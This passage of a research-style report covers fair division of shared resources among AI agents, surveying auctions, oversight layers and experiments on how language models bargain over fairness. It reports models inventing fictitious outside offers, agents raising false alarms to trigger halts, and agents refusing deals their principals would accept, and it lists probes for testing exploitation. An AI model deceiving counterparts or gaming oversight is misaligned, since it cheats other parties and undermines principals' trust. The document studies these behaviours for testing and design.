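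Learned rules also lack the guarantees of simpler mechanisms. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that a participant could learn to disrupt a trained mechanism, and that people who know their behaviour will become training data may try to influence the final rule. Models that imitate human play can be unreliable in situations the recordings do not cover. Networks are hard to explain, and the mechanism in the four-player experiment had no memory so that the researchers could describe what it did. The review reports that practitioners do not consider such mechanisms ready for real use, especially for redistributing wealth.

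For now, the safest use of this method is to search for promising rules before launch. If a network finds one that people can write down as a formula, as in the four-player game, the designer can publish and run that formula.

### What people can still control

People cannot review a division every tenth of a second, but they can make the main decisions beforehand. They can choose the criterion, the units, the weights for entitlements, the rule for ties and the largest claim an agent may make without approval. They can also decide who may stop the system and what happens to the goods if someone does.

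Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same starting budget of a virtual currency, an idea they take from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The users' agents then bid for computing power, data or priority. The auction succeeds if it passes Dworkin's *envy test*, a form of envy-freeness that also counts unspent currency.

Suppose A and B each have 100 credits that they can use only for accelerator time. At 2 credits an hour, each can buy 50 hours and all the hours are sold, which matches the Nash solution. If the agents also need other goods, each can save credits for what its user wants most. The auction needs no exchange rate between A's points and B's.

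But equal budgets are themselves a fairness criterion. A utilitarian agent would object that the auction gives A 50 hours instead of 60. If B's principal paid for 70 of the hours, it would want budgets in the ratio of 30 to 70, which would give A 30 hours, the same as the weighted Nash solution. Tomašev and colleagues also object that more capable agents may bid better, so equal budgets do not give users equal power, and that people without agents have no one to bid for them. One person could also claim several budgets under false names, so Tomašev and colleagues propose checking that each account belongs to a different person. Some systems do this by scanning irises, which many people will be reluctant to accept.

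The proposed supervision during trading has three layers. In the first, automated overseers watch the market and flag signs of fraud or instability. The second, also automated, can freeze an account or a transaction while it gathers evidence. In the third, human experts review only the most difficult or important cases. All three layers depend on records that nobody can alter.

Human reviewers can handle only a tiny share of decisions. Running a batch every 100 milliseconds produces 864,000 batches a day. If one batch in 10,000 needs a 20-minute human review, the operator needs about four full-time reviewers. If one in 1,000 does, it needs 36. Automated overseers must therefore be accurate, yet Tomašev and colleagues list false statements and vulnerability to manipulation among the known flaws of current agents. Overseers built on the same models may share those flaws.

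Freezing a transaction also affects the bargaining. If a halt leaves the accelerator idle, an agent that loses little from the idle time can threaten to raise false alarms. If the system instead switches to a fixed division, any agent that prefers that division has a reason to cause a halt. The operator should publish the fallback in advance, keep it brief and penalize agents for alarms that turn out to be false.

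An appeal cannot recover computing time already used, but it can award hours in later batches. If a review finds that A received 60 hours when the agreed rule gave it 50, B can have 10 of A's hours the next day. The reviewer needs a record of the reports, their arrival times, the version of the code and any random numbers, so that rerunning the mechanism produces the same result. These records can reveal how much a principal is willing to pay. Tomašev and colleagues suggest *zero-knowledge proofs*, which would let an agent prove, for example, that it can afford a purchase without revealing its whole budget.

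Some disputes are about what a rule means. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute proposes *Model Specification Institutions* to settle them at the speed of AI agents. Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write standards and judge example cases. An agent facing an unclear case could then query a service that either asks a human jury or predicts what the jury would decide, with regular checks against real verdicts. Certificates and reputation records would identify agents that follow the rulings, and other agents could refuse to deal with the rest.

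Such a service could tell A and B whether paying for hours in advance creates a claim to them. Both would get the same answer in milliseconds, an advantage over leaving each agent to its own interpretation. But predictions will be least reliable in the new cases where agents most need a ruling. The essay also holds that a stable order needs one shared classification of acceptable behaviour. Agents from separate communities may recognise different institutions, and then they have to bargain over whose ruling applies. The proposal works best for principals who already belong to the same trade association or live under the same law.

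### An order of operations

Tomašev and colleagues recommend trying agent markets in supervised pilots first, such as a campus energy grid or a city's delivery fleet. A designer can start even more cautiously by running the mechanism on past requests without allocating anything. The table lists the steps for a live system in order, with the signs that a step is failing.

| Step | What to do | Signs of failure |
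|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the rules | Publish the criterion, units, weights, tie rule, fallback and code | Principals send extra agents; two runs on the same reports give different results |
| 2. Open a batch | Announce the goods a full interval before the close | Faster agents keep getting more; requests bunch just before the close |
| 3. Check reports | Compare claims with later use, and recheck values after a change of model | Agents leave hours unused; an agent's values jump although its principal's needs have not changed |
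| 4. Compute | Use an exact method, or a published approximation if time runs out | More batches run out of time; a new starting point changes the division |
| 5. Check and allocate | Test for waste and for envy beyond one good before releasing anything | Goods stay idle; the same agent falls short in batch after batch |
| 6. Record and review | Save everything needed to repeat the run, and repay errors in later batches | Appeals pile up; alarms mostly hit one agent's rivals |
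| 7. Revise | Change the rules only on set dates and by the agreed procedure | Operators make frequent exceptions; agents hold back requests until a change takes effect |

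## Testing the procedures on learning agents, language models and people

A scheduler can pass all of those checks when one company supplies every agent, then fail when agents built elsewhere join with different fairness criteria. Stastny and colleagues tested this in 2021 with small learning programs. Their work is still the most direct evidence, because most later experiments have agents compete over who gets more without giving them different criteria.

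### Learning agents trained apart

The researchers used four games. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game each have one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid and can gain by taking coins of the other's colour. The other two games have several ways to cooperate. One repeats the concert game described at the start, where Bach gives the players 4 and 1 and Stravinsky gives them 2 each. The other is a new version of the Coin Game, in which both players must step on a "Cooperation" coin together to collect it, but only the player of the matching colour can collect a "Disagreement" coin. Collecting only Cooperation coins gives the largest total payoff, but one player gains more from them. A welfare function that also penalises inequality lets the other player occasionally take a Disagreement coin without retaliation.

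Some agents used a form of tit-for-tat. They learned one way of playing that maximises a chosen welfare function and another that punishes, and switched to punishment when the other player seemed to stop cooperating. Other agents used LOLA, an algorithm that needs no welfare function. It accounts for how an agent's own moves will change what the other agent learns.

*Self-play* measures how well two agents do after training together. *Cross-play* pairs agents that trained separately, as agents from two companies would. Scoring these games by a single welfare function would take sides in the dispute. For each welfare function in the experiment, the researchers therefore divided the improvement over no deal by the largest possible improvement, and kept the highest result:

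normalised score = max over *w* of [*w*(outcome) − *w*(no deal)] / [*w*(best outcome) − *w*(no deal)].

Under the utilitarian and equal-gains criteria, giving A 60 hours on the accelerator scores 1, and so does giving A 25 hours, because each is the best outcome under one of the two criteria. Giving A 50 hours scores 200/220, or 0.91, and leaving the machine idle scores 0.

Separately trained agents typically cooperated in the two games with one cooperative outcome. In the other two games, the score fell slightly when the agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones.

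Nobody had given the LOLA agents a fairness criterion in the concert game, but different training runs still settled on different concerts. Each pair did well in self-play, while agents from different pairs often failed to coordinate because they went to different concerts. Two companies can therefore end up with a normative disagreement that neither chose.

Tit-for-tat failed in two ways. In the concert game, an agent gains nothing by going to the wrong concert, so the algorithm did not classify a mismatch as cheating and had no other way to respond. In the new Coin Game, it classified some moves as cheating and punished them when the other agent was only following a different welfare function.

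### The price of flexibility

To fix both problems, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. The agent starts with one of them and draws again from its set if the other player appears to be following a different one. It punishes only behaviour that looks like real cheating. In the concert game, these *norm-adaptive* agents came close to the Pareto frontier and failed to coordinate only when their two sets had no function in common.

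Agents take longer to settle on the same criterion when they have large sets to choose from. If two agents share the same two criteria and both draw at random after every mismatch, they lose one round on average before they match. With ten criteria, they lose nine. Losing nine rounds hardly matters over ten thousand, but it could ruin a short series of deals. An agent can match sooner by giving more weight to the criteria its partner is likely to use.

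A flexible agent can also be exploited. If it accepts both criteria and meets an agent that accepts only one, the two always settle on the other agent's criterion. The next table shows the average payoffs to A and B on the accelerator, ignoring the rounds they lose before they settle. If both agents are flexible, they use each criterion half the time.

| | B accepts both criteria | B accepts only equal gains |
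|---|---|---|
| A accepts both criteria | (127.5, 57.5) | (75, 75) |
| A accepts only the largest total | (180, 40) | (0, 0) |

B can gain 17.5 points against a flexible A by removing one criterion from its list. B's expected gain is positive whenever it puts the chance that A is also inflexible below about 30%. The threshold for A is about 41%. If each expects the other to be flexible, both will be inflexible and the machine will stand idle.

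This is the trade-off between robustness and exploitability. An agent that accepts more fairness criteria is more likely to reach an agreement, but one that accepts fewer gets a better agreement from a flexible partner. Stastny and colleagues don't resolve this trade-off, but the random refusals discussed earlier can remove the incentive to be inflexible, at a loss that can be calculated. Suppose A considers the 57.5 points that B gets from a flexible partner fair, and accepts equal gains from an inflexible B just under 77% of the time. B then no longer profits from inflexibility, because it expects slightly less than 57.5 points. A also expects about 57.5 points, instead of the 75 it would get by always accepting, and the machine is idle in about 23% of rounds.

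The experiments assumed that both agents had the same correct model of the game, including each other's payoffs. The researchers also wrote the list of welfare functions and the switching rule by hand. Language-model agents work with much vaguer ideas of fairness, which can change with the task.

### Which criteria language models apply

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models from 2024 to divide indivisible goods fairly, with 100 attempts at each problem. They compared the models' answers with people's answers to the same problems in a 2007 study.

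In one example, the first person values goods A, B and C at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25. Giving C to the first person and A to the second leaves each with 35 but wastes B. Giving A to the first person and the rest to the second yields 45 and 65, the best possible result for the worse-off person. Giving A and C to the first person and B to the second yields 80 and 40, the largest total.

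People often chose the most equal division, but the models rarely did unless it was also envy-free. When there was money to hand out too, OpenAI's GPT-4o used it to reduce inequality, while the models from Anthropic, Google and Meta did not. Yet both GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently favored equality when they picked from a list of divisions instead of creating their own.

Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, put seven models in the position of someone receiving a share. They gave the models questions that 150 people had answered, about four pirates dividing ten items. In one question, the respondent values the whole treasure at $236 and the items they receive at $73. That is more than a quarter of the total, so the share is *proportional*.

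Most of the models were less likely than people to accept shares that met the proportional standard or one of two weaker standards. People who saw only their own share accepted 80% of these, and people who saw everyone's share accepted 86%. GPT-5.6 Terra, the most recent model in the study, accepted 33% when shown only its own share and 19% when shown everyone's. The rate for Google's Gemma 3 rose from 4% to 43% when it was shown everyone's share. A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was close to people, at 77% and 73%. An agent built on one of the less accepting models could reject deals that its principal would have been happy with.

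Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models and found that the fairness criterion they used depended largely on the question. When a model saw only its own share and had to say whether it was acceptable, it mostly checked whether the share was proportional. When it also knew how the others valued the bundles, it mostly checked for envy. When it had to choose between keeping its share and swapping, it usually considered only its own payoff, unless the allocation was already envy-free.

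These disagreements were about criteria, but nobody bargained, and the human answers came mainly from the United States and Canada. Wording matters for a designer because the same agent may apply one criterion when asked "Is 40 hours acceptable?" and another when asked "Would you rather have the other agent's hours?" It is safer for the principal to choose a formula and for ordinary code to compute the agent's ranking from it.

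### Whether an assigned criterion survives

Many principals will instead write a fairness rule into the agent's instructions. Hosseini and Khanna found that models did not reliably follow such a rule even without an opponent, although GPT-4o followed it more consistently than the others.

Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, ran 600 debates in which two opposing agents had three rounds to divide intensive-care beds, ventilators, drugs and nursing hours among eight patients. The agents ran on the open-weight models Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. One agent received documents on one of six ethical frameworks. The other had either no framework or instructions to favour certain demographic groups over clinical need.

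An agent with Rawls's framework should protect the worst-off patient. Its final allocation met on average 67% of that patient's needs against an opponent without a framework and 59% against the biased opponent, so the agent conceded a little but mostly kept its position. The opponents' own final allocations met only 37% and 6%, respectively.

In the study by Chaki and colleagues, the two agents' allocations were still far apart at the end of the debate, so a hospital would need a further rule to choose between them. The figures therefore support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that a debate can produce a joint allocation fairer than either agent would have reached alone.

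The framework an agent received also did not reliably predict how it behaved. The utilitarian agent should have achieved the highest expected survival score, but it scored 5.17, while an agent told to give priority to the disadvantaged scored 5.54. The agent that prioritized the disadvantaged also did better for the worst-off patient than the Rawlsian agent did. The measure is crude because it counts a need as met once the patient receives any amount, even one hour of nursing. The debates test whether a criterion survives pressure, but they don't test whether two criteria can be reconciled, because none of them set two frameworks against each other.

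*Sharing the Road* (Zhou, Chen and Li, November 2026) tested a looser instruction. Two copies of Gemma 3 divided road space, one acting for self-driving cars and the other for human drivers. Each claimed a share in up to five rounds, and they had a deal once their claims added up to no more than the whole road. The researchers told each agent either to seek a division fair to both sides or to get as much as possible, and gave both agents general facts about traffic and safety.

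| Instructions | Negotiations that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| Both aggressive | 31.9% |
| Only the human drivers' agent fair | 54.8% |
| Only the self-driving cars' agent fair | 83.7% |
| Both fair | 99.3% |

Two fair agents almost always agreed, but they often claimed too little of the road, and only 72.6% of their negotiations met the researchers' efficiency threshold. When two aggressive agents did agree, they used 96% of the road on average. The mechanism left unclaimed space empty, but a designer could recover it by dividing it under a fixed rule.

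The agents mainly disagreed about shares rather than criteria. When traffic was equal on both sides, the aggressive agents reached agreement in 1 of 15 attempts (7%), compared with 35% of attempts otherwise. If they had disagreed about criteria, equal traffic should have made agreement easier, because an even split would have been the obvious answer.

The agents did differ over criteria in one case. The human drivers' agent, although told to be fair, argued that people's reaction times vary, so they need larger safety gaps and more space. It seems to have understood fairness as meeting needs. Without the traffic facts, agreements in that condition rose from 54.8% to 70.4%. "Be fair" is an incomplete instruction, and an agent may fill in the rest with whatever information it has. The experiment used one small model and three attempts per setting, so the rates may not hold elsewhere.

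Instructions about bargaining style can also affect outcomes less than they appear to. In Project Deal, the employee marketplace described earlier, Anthropic found that telling agents to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether items sold or, once asking prices were taken into account, on their sale prices. But the agents could follow instructions about manner very well. One negotiated throughout as a cowboy down on his luck, at its principal's request. A designer should therefore judge whether an agent applies a criterion by the divisions it accepts rather than by how it talks.

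### What an agreement is worth

Language models generally reach agreement easily. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 160 buying and selling tasks covering shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rentals. Each model played both buyer and seller, bargaining over price and terms such as delivery time or lease length. No model ran out of time in more than 8.2% of its negotiations.

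The deals themselves were much worse, capturing on average between 57% and 67% of the value available. The agents could have created more value by settling each term in favor of the side that cared more about it and using the price to divide the gain, but they missed many of these trades. Liu and colleagues counted a deal as fair and efficient if it captured at least about 95% of the value and the product of the two sides' shares was at least 0.2. A deal that captured all the value could meet this standard with a split as uneven as about 72 to 28. No model met the standard in more than 8.9% of its agreements.

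The benchmark also has a built-in fairness criterion. Its quality score is four times the product of the two sides' shares, which is a version of the Nash solution. A deal that captures all the value but splits it 80 to 20 scores 0.64, and so does a deal that wastes a fifth of the value and gives each side 40% of the total. A utilitarian would prefer the first deal, and an agent that favours equal gains would prefer the second. The agents were bargaining over shares, but comparing them by this score means choosing one fairness criterion over others.

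The five models' average overall score fell from 36.4 out of 100 in markets with one buyer and one seller to 30.7 in markets with more participants. Bansal and colleagues found a similar effect in their simulated market, where some models came close to the best possible result for consumers when they saw only the three most suitable businesses. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, consumers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Even under a fair rule for dividing gains, participants lose the benefit of any trades their agents fail to find.

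In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), agents also did poorly on a bargaining benchmark when their positions were unequal. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents restrained themselves when they valued the goods similarly, but switched abruptly to selfish play once their valuations were far apart. An agent that looks fair in a balanced test may therefore behave very differently in the unequal cases where fairness criteria conflict.

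*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people in a game where groups of three traded coloured chips over nine turns. Everyone valued a green chip at $0.50, but each player had private values for the other colours, between $0.10 and $1. The researchers ran the game with 216 people, who kept their gains, and repeated it from the same starting positions with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a *Bayesian* agent. This agent is a purpose-built program that updates its estimates of the others' values after each trade and proposes the trade with the largest expected gain for itself.

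In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of what the best possible trading would have achieved, and GPT-4o achieved 62%. Across all versions, the Bayesian agents achieved 74–80% and Gemini 42–45%. People and GPT-4o got similar totals in different ways. People tended to offer one chip for one chip, and many said afterwards that they had tried to be fair or to cooperate. GPT-4o often offered more chips than it asked for, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered and were often refused, but still earned the most.

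Swapping chips one for one is a kind of fairness rule that ignores what the chips are worth. In one game, a player traded nine red chips, worth $0.10 each to her, for nine blue ones worth $0.30 each, and gained $1.80. But the players were trying to earn money, and none had a rival fairness criterion to defend. The three types of bargainer also never played against one another. Generous offers work well between copies of a generous model, but a Bayesian agent would probably exploit them.

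In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Feng and colleagues also found that language-model agents were more inclined to agree than people, which raises efficiency but may increase inequality. This is compatible with the strict judgements that Han and colleagues recorded, because a model may call a share unacceptable when asked and still agree to it in a negotiation.

### People with rival ideas of fairness

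Economists have studied conflicts over fairness criteria among people for decades. In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan (1982) had pairs of people divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a prize, which was $20 for one player and $5 for the other. If the two didn't agree in time, neither got anything.

The Nash solution gives each player 50 tickets, because it does not depend on the size of the prizes. Giving the $20 player 20 tickets and the $5 player 80 would instead equalize their expected winnings at $4 each. Pairs agreed on roughly 50 tickets each when the $5 player did not know the other prize. When that player did know, agreements clustered around both the 50-50 and 20-80 divisions, and the $20 player received about a third of the tickets on average.

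Each side had an incentive to favour the criterion that gave it more, so the experiment cannot show whether players sincerely believed in the criteria they argued for. It does show that giving players information can introduce a fairness criterion into the bargaining. Bargaining failed most often, in about a third of pairs, when only the $5 player knew both prizes and neither player could tell what the other knew. Designers should expect more arguments for equal gains if they publish every agent's payoffs, and they risk more breakdowns if they reveal the payoffs to only one side.

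In *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims* (2005), Simon Gächter and Arno Riedl let people earn claims to a sum of money through a knowledge quiz, with larger claims for those who did better. The sum then turned out to be too small to satisfy both people's claims. The claims had no legal force, but they affected opening offers, concessions and whether the pair reached an agreement.

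In a companion study the following year, Gächter and Riedl asked uninvolved people what would be fair. Most favoured cutting both claims by the same proportion, but the agreements bargainers reached were closer to equal awards. For the accelerator, those two rules differ by 12.5 hours. People here disagreed over criteria as well as shares, so a survey of principals is a poor forecast of what their agents will agree to.

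Alexander Cappelen and colleagues (2007), in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, estimated how common different fairness criteria are. Participants invested money at randomly set rates of return, and then each proposed how to divide a pair's combined income. Suppose one person invests 200 and gets back four times as much, and the other invests 100 and gets back twice as much, for a total of 1,000. The first person gets 500 under an equal split and 800 if each keeps what they produced. A third criterion holds people responsible for how much they invested but not for their luck, so it divides the total in proportion to investment and gives the first person 667.

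About two-fifths of participants fitted the first view, about two-fifths the third, and just under a fifth the second. They disagreed about criteria but did not have to reach an agreement, because one person's proposal took effect. At these proportions, two people drawn at random would hold different views more than 60% of the time. Agents that represent people faithfully will disagree in the same way.

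Evidence on people bargaining with AI is thinner. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* describes an experiment by Chen and Huang (2026) in which human retailers negotiated with language-model suppliers over how much each side would get. The suppliers reproduced many patterns of bargaining between people, but behaved stably only when the researchers gave them guidance on the lowest profit to accept. Qian and colleagues suspect that people will become more aggressive once they learn that their opponent is a language model that concedes easily, and that programs that bargain harshly could weaken people's habit of making fair offers. Their experiment could not test either prediction.

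### A test protocol for the designer

Because so few of these experiments pair independently built agents with different criteria, a designer has to run that test before launch. At least three teams that share no code should each build an agent for every permitted criterion, preferably on models from different developers. With four criteria, that makes 12 agents. Letting each of them play A against each of them playing B gives 144 pairings:

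- 12 in which an agent meets its own copy
- 24 in which two teams' agents have the same criterion
- 108 in which the agents have different criteria.

A drop in performance from the first group to the second suggests incompatible engineering, such as different ways of reading an offer. A further drop in the third group shows how much disagreement about fairness reduces performance. With 100 runs per pairing, an observed agreement rate of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to identify the worst pairings.

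The designer should then score every result under every permitted criterion. The next table gives these scores for the accelerator, with 1 as the best possible score. The Kalai-Smorodinsky score is based on the smaller of the two agents' fractions of their best case, and the equal-gains score is based on the smaller payoff.

| Result | Utilitarian | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
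| 60 hours to A | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 42.5 hours to A | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| 25 hours to A | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 25 hours to A, 50 to B, 25 idle | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Stastny and colleagues' method keeps only the highest score in each row. This suits their purpose of detecting failed cooperation, but it gives a complete surrender by either side a perfect score and the compromise at 42.5 hours a slightly lower one. Keeping only the lowest score reverses that order but adds an unstated preference for equality between criteria. Publishing the whole row avoids the choice and lets each principal look up its own column.

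Agreement rates can look excellent because one side always gives in, so the protocol also needs agents that try to exploit the others.

| Probe | What the tester changes | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow list | one agent drops every criterion except its favourite | its payoff rises |
| Extreme opening | one agent starts with a larger demand, with the same payoffs as before | the final division moves towards it |
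| Invented offer | one agent claims an outside offer that does not exist | it receives more |
| Hidden clause | a generous offer contains a ruinous condition | the other agent accepts |
| Unequal models | a stronger and a weaker model swap sides | the weaker one does worse on both sides |

Existing studies give reasons to include each probe after the first. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that agents worked out what their partner valued but failed to use it, so opening offers influenced the final deals more than the agents' real values did. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), some models, most often OpenAI's o4-mini, invented outside offers while bargaining. Liu and colleagues tested hidden clauses, such as a right to refunds for a century, which GPT-5.4 and a Qwen model consistently refused. This is encouraging, but the attacker followed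 a fixed script. In Project Deal, the average price was $24.18 when a stronger Claude model sold to a weaker one, compared with $18.63 between two stronger ones.

For each probe, the tester should record the exploiter's gain, the other agent's loss, and the result when both try the same exploit. A mechanism that makes narrow lists unprofitable by leaving the machine idle in a quarter of rounds may suit a busy public market, where others will copy any exploit that works. Two firms with a long-term contract might accept some exploitation to keep the machine running.

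The tests should also cover a range of asymmetries. If A earned 1 point an hour, the Nash and equal-gains divisions would both give it 50 hours, so a test would reveal no conflict. If A earned 3 points an hour, the two divisions would differ by 25 hours. Repeating each case with different wording and with more or less information about the other side will show whether an agent's criterion is stable.

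Finally, principals should review a sample of the deals their agents refused, because an agent may be stricter than the person it represents. They should see each deal's payoffs and the best available alternatives, since the Project Deal participants did not notice when a weaker model had cost them money.

A full round of 144 pairings with 100 runs each comes to 14,400 negotiations, which takes four hours at one second per negotiation. When a principal replaces one agent with a newer model, only 23 pairings change, and the tester can repeat those in about 40 minutes.
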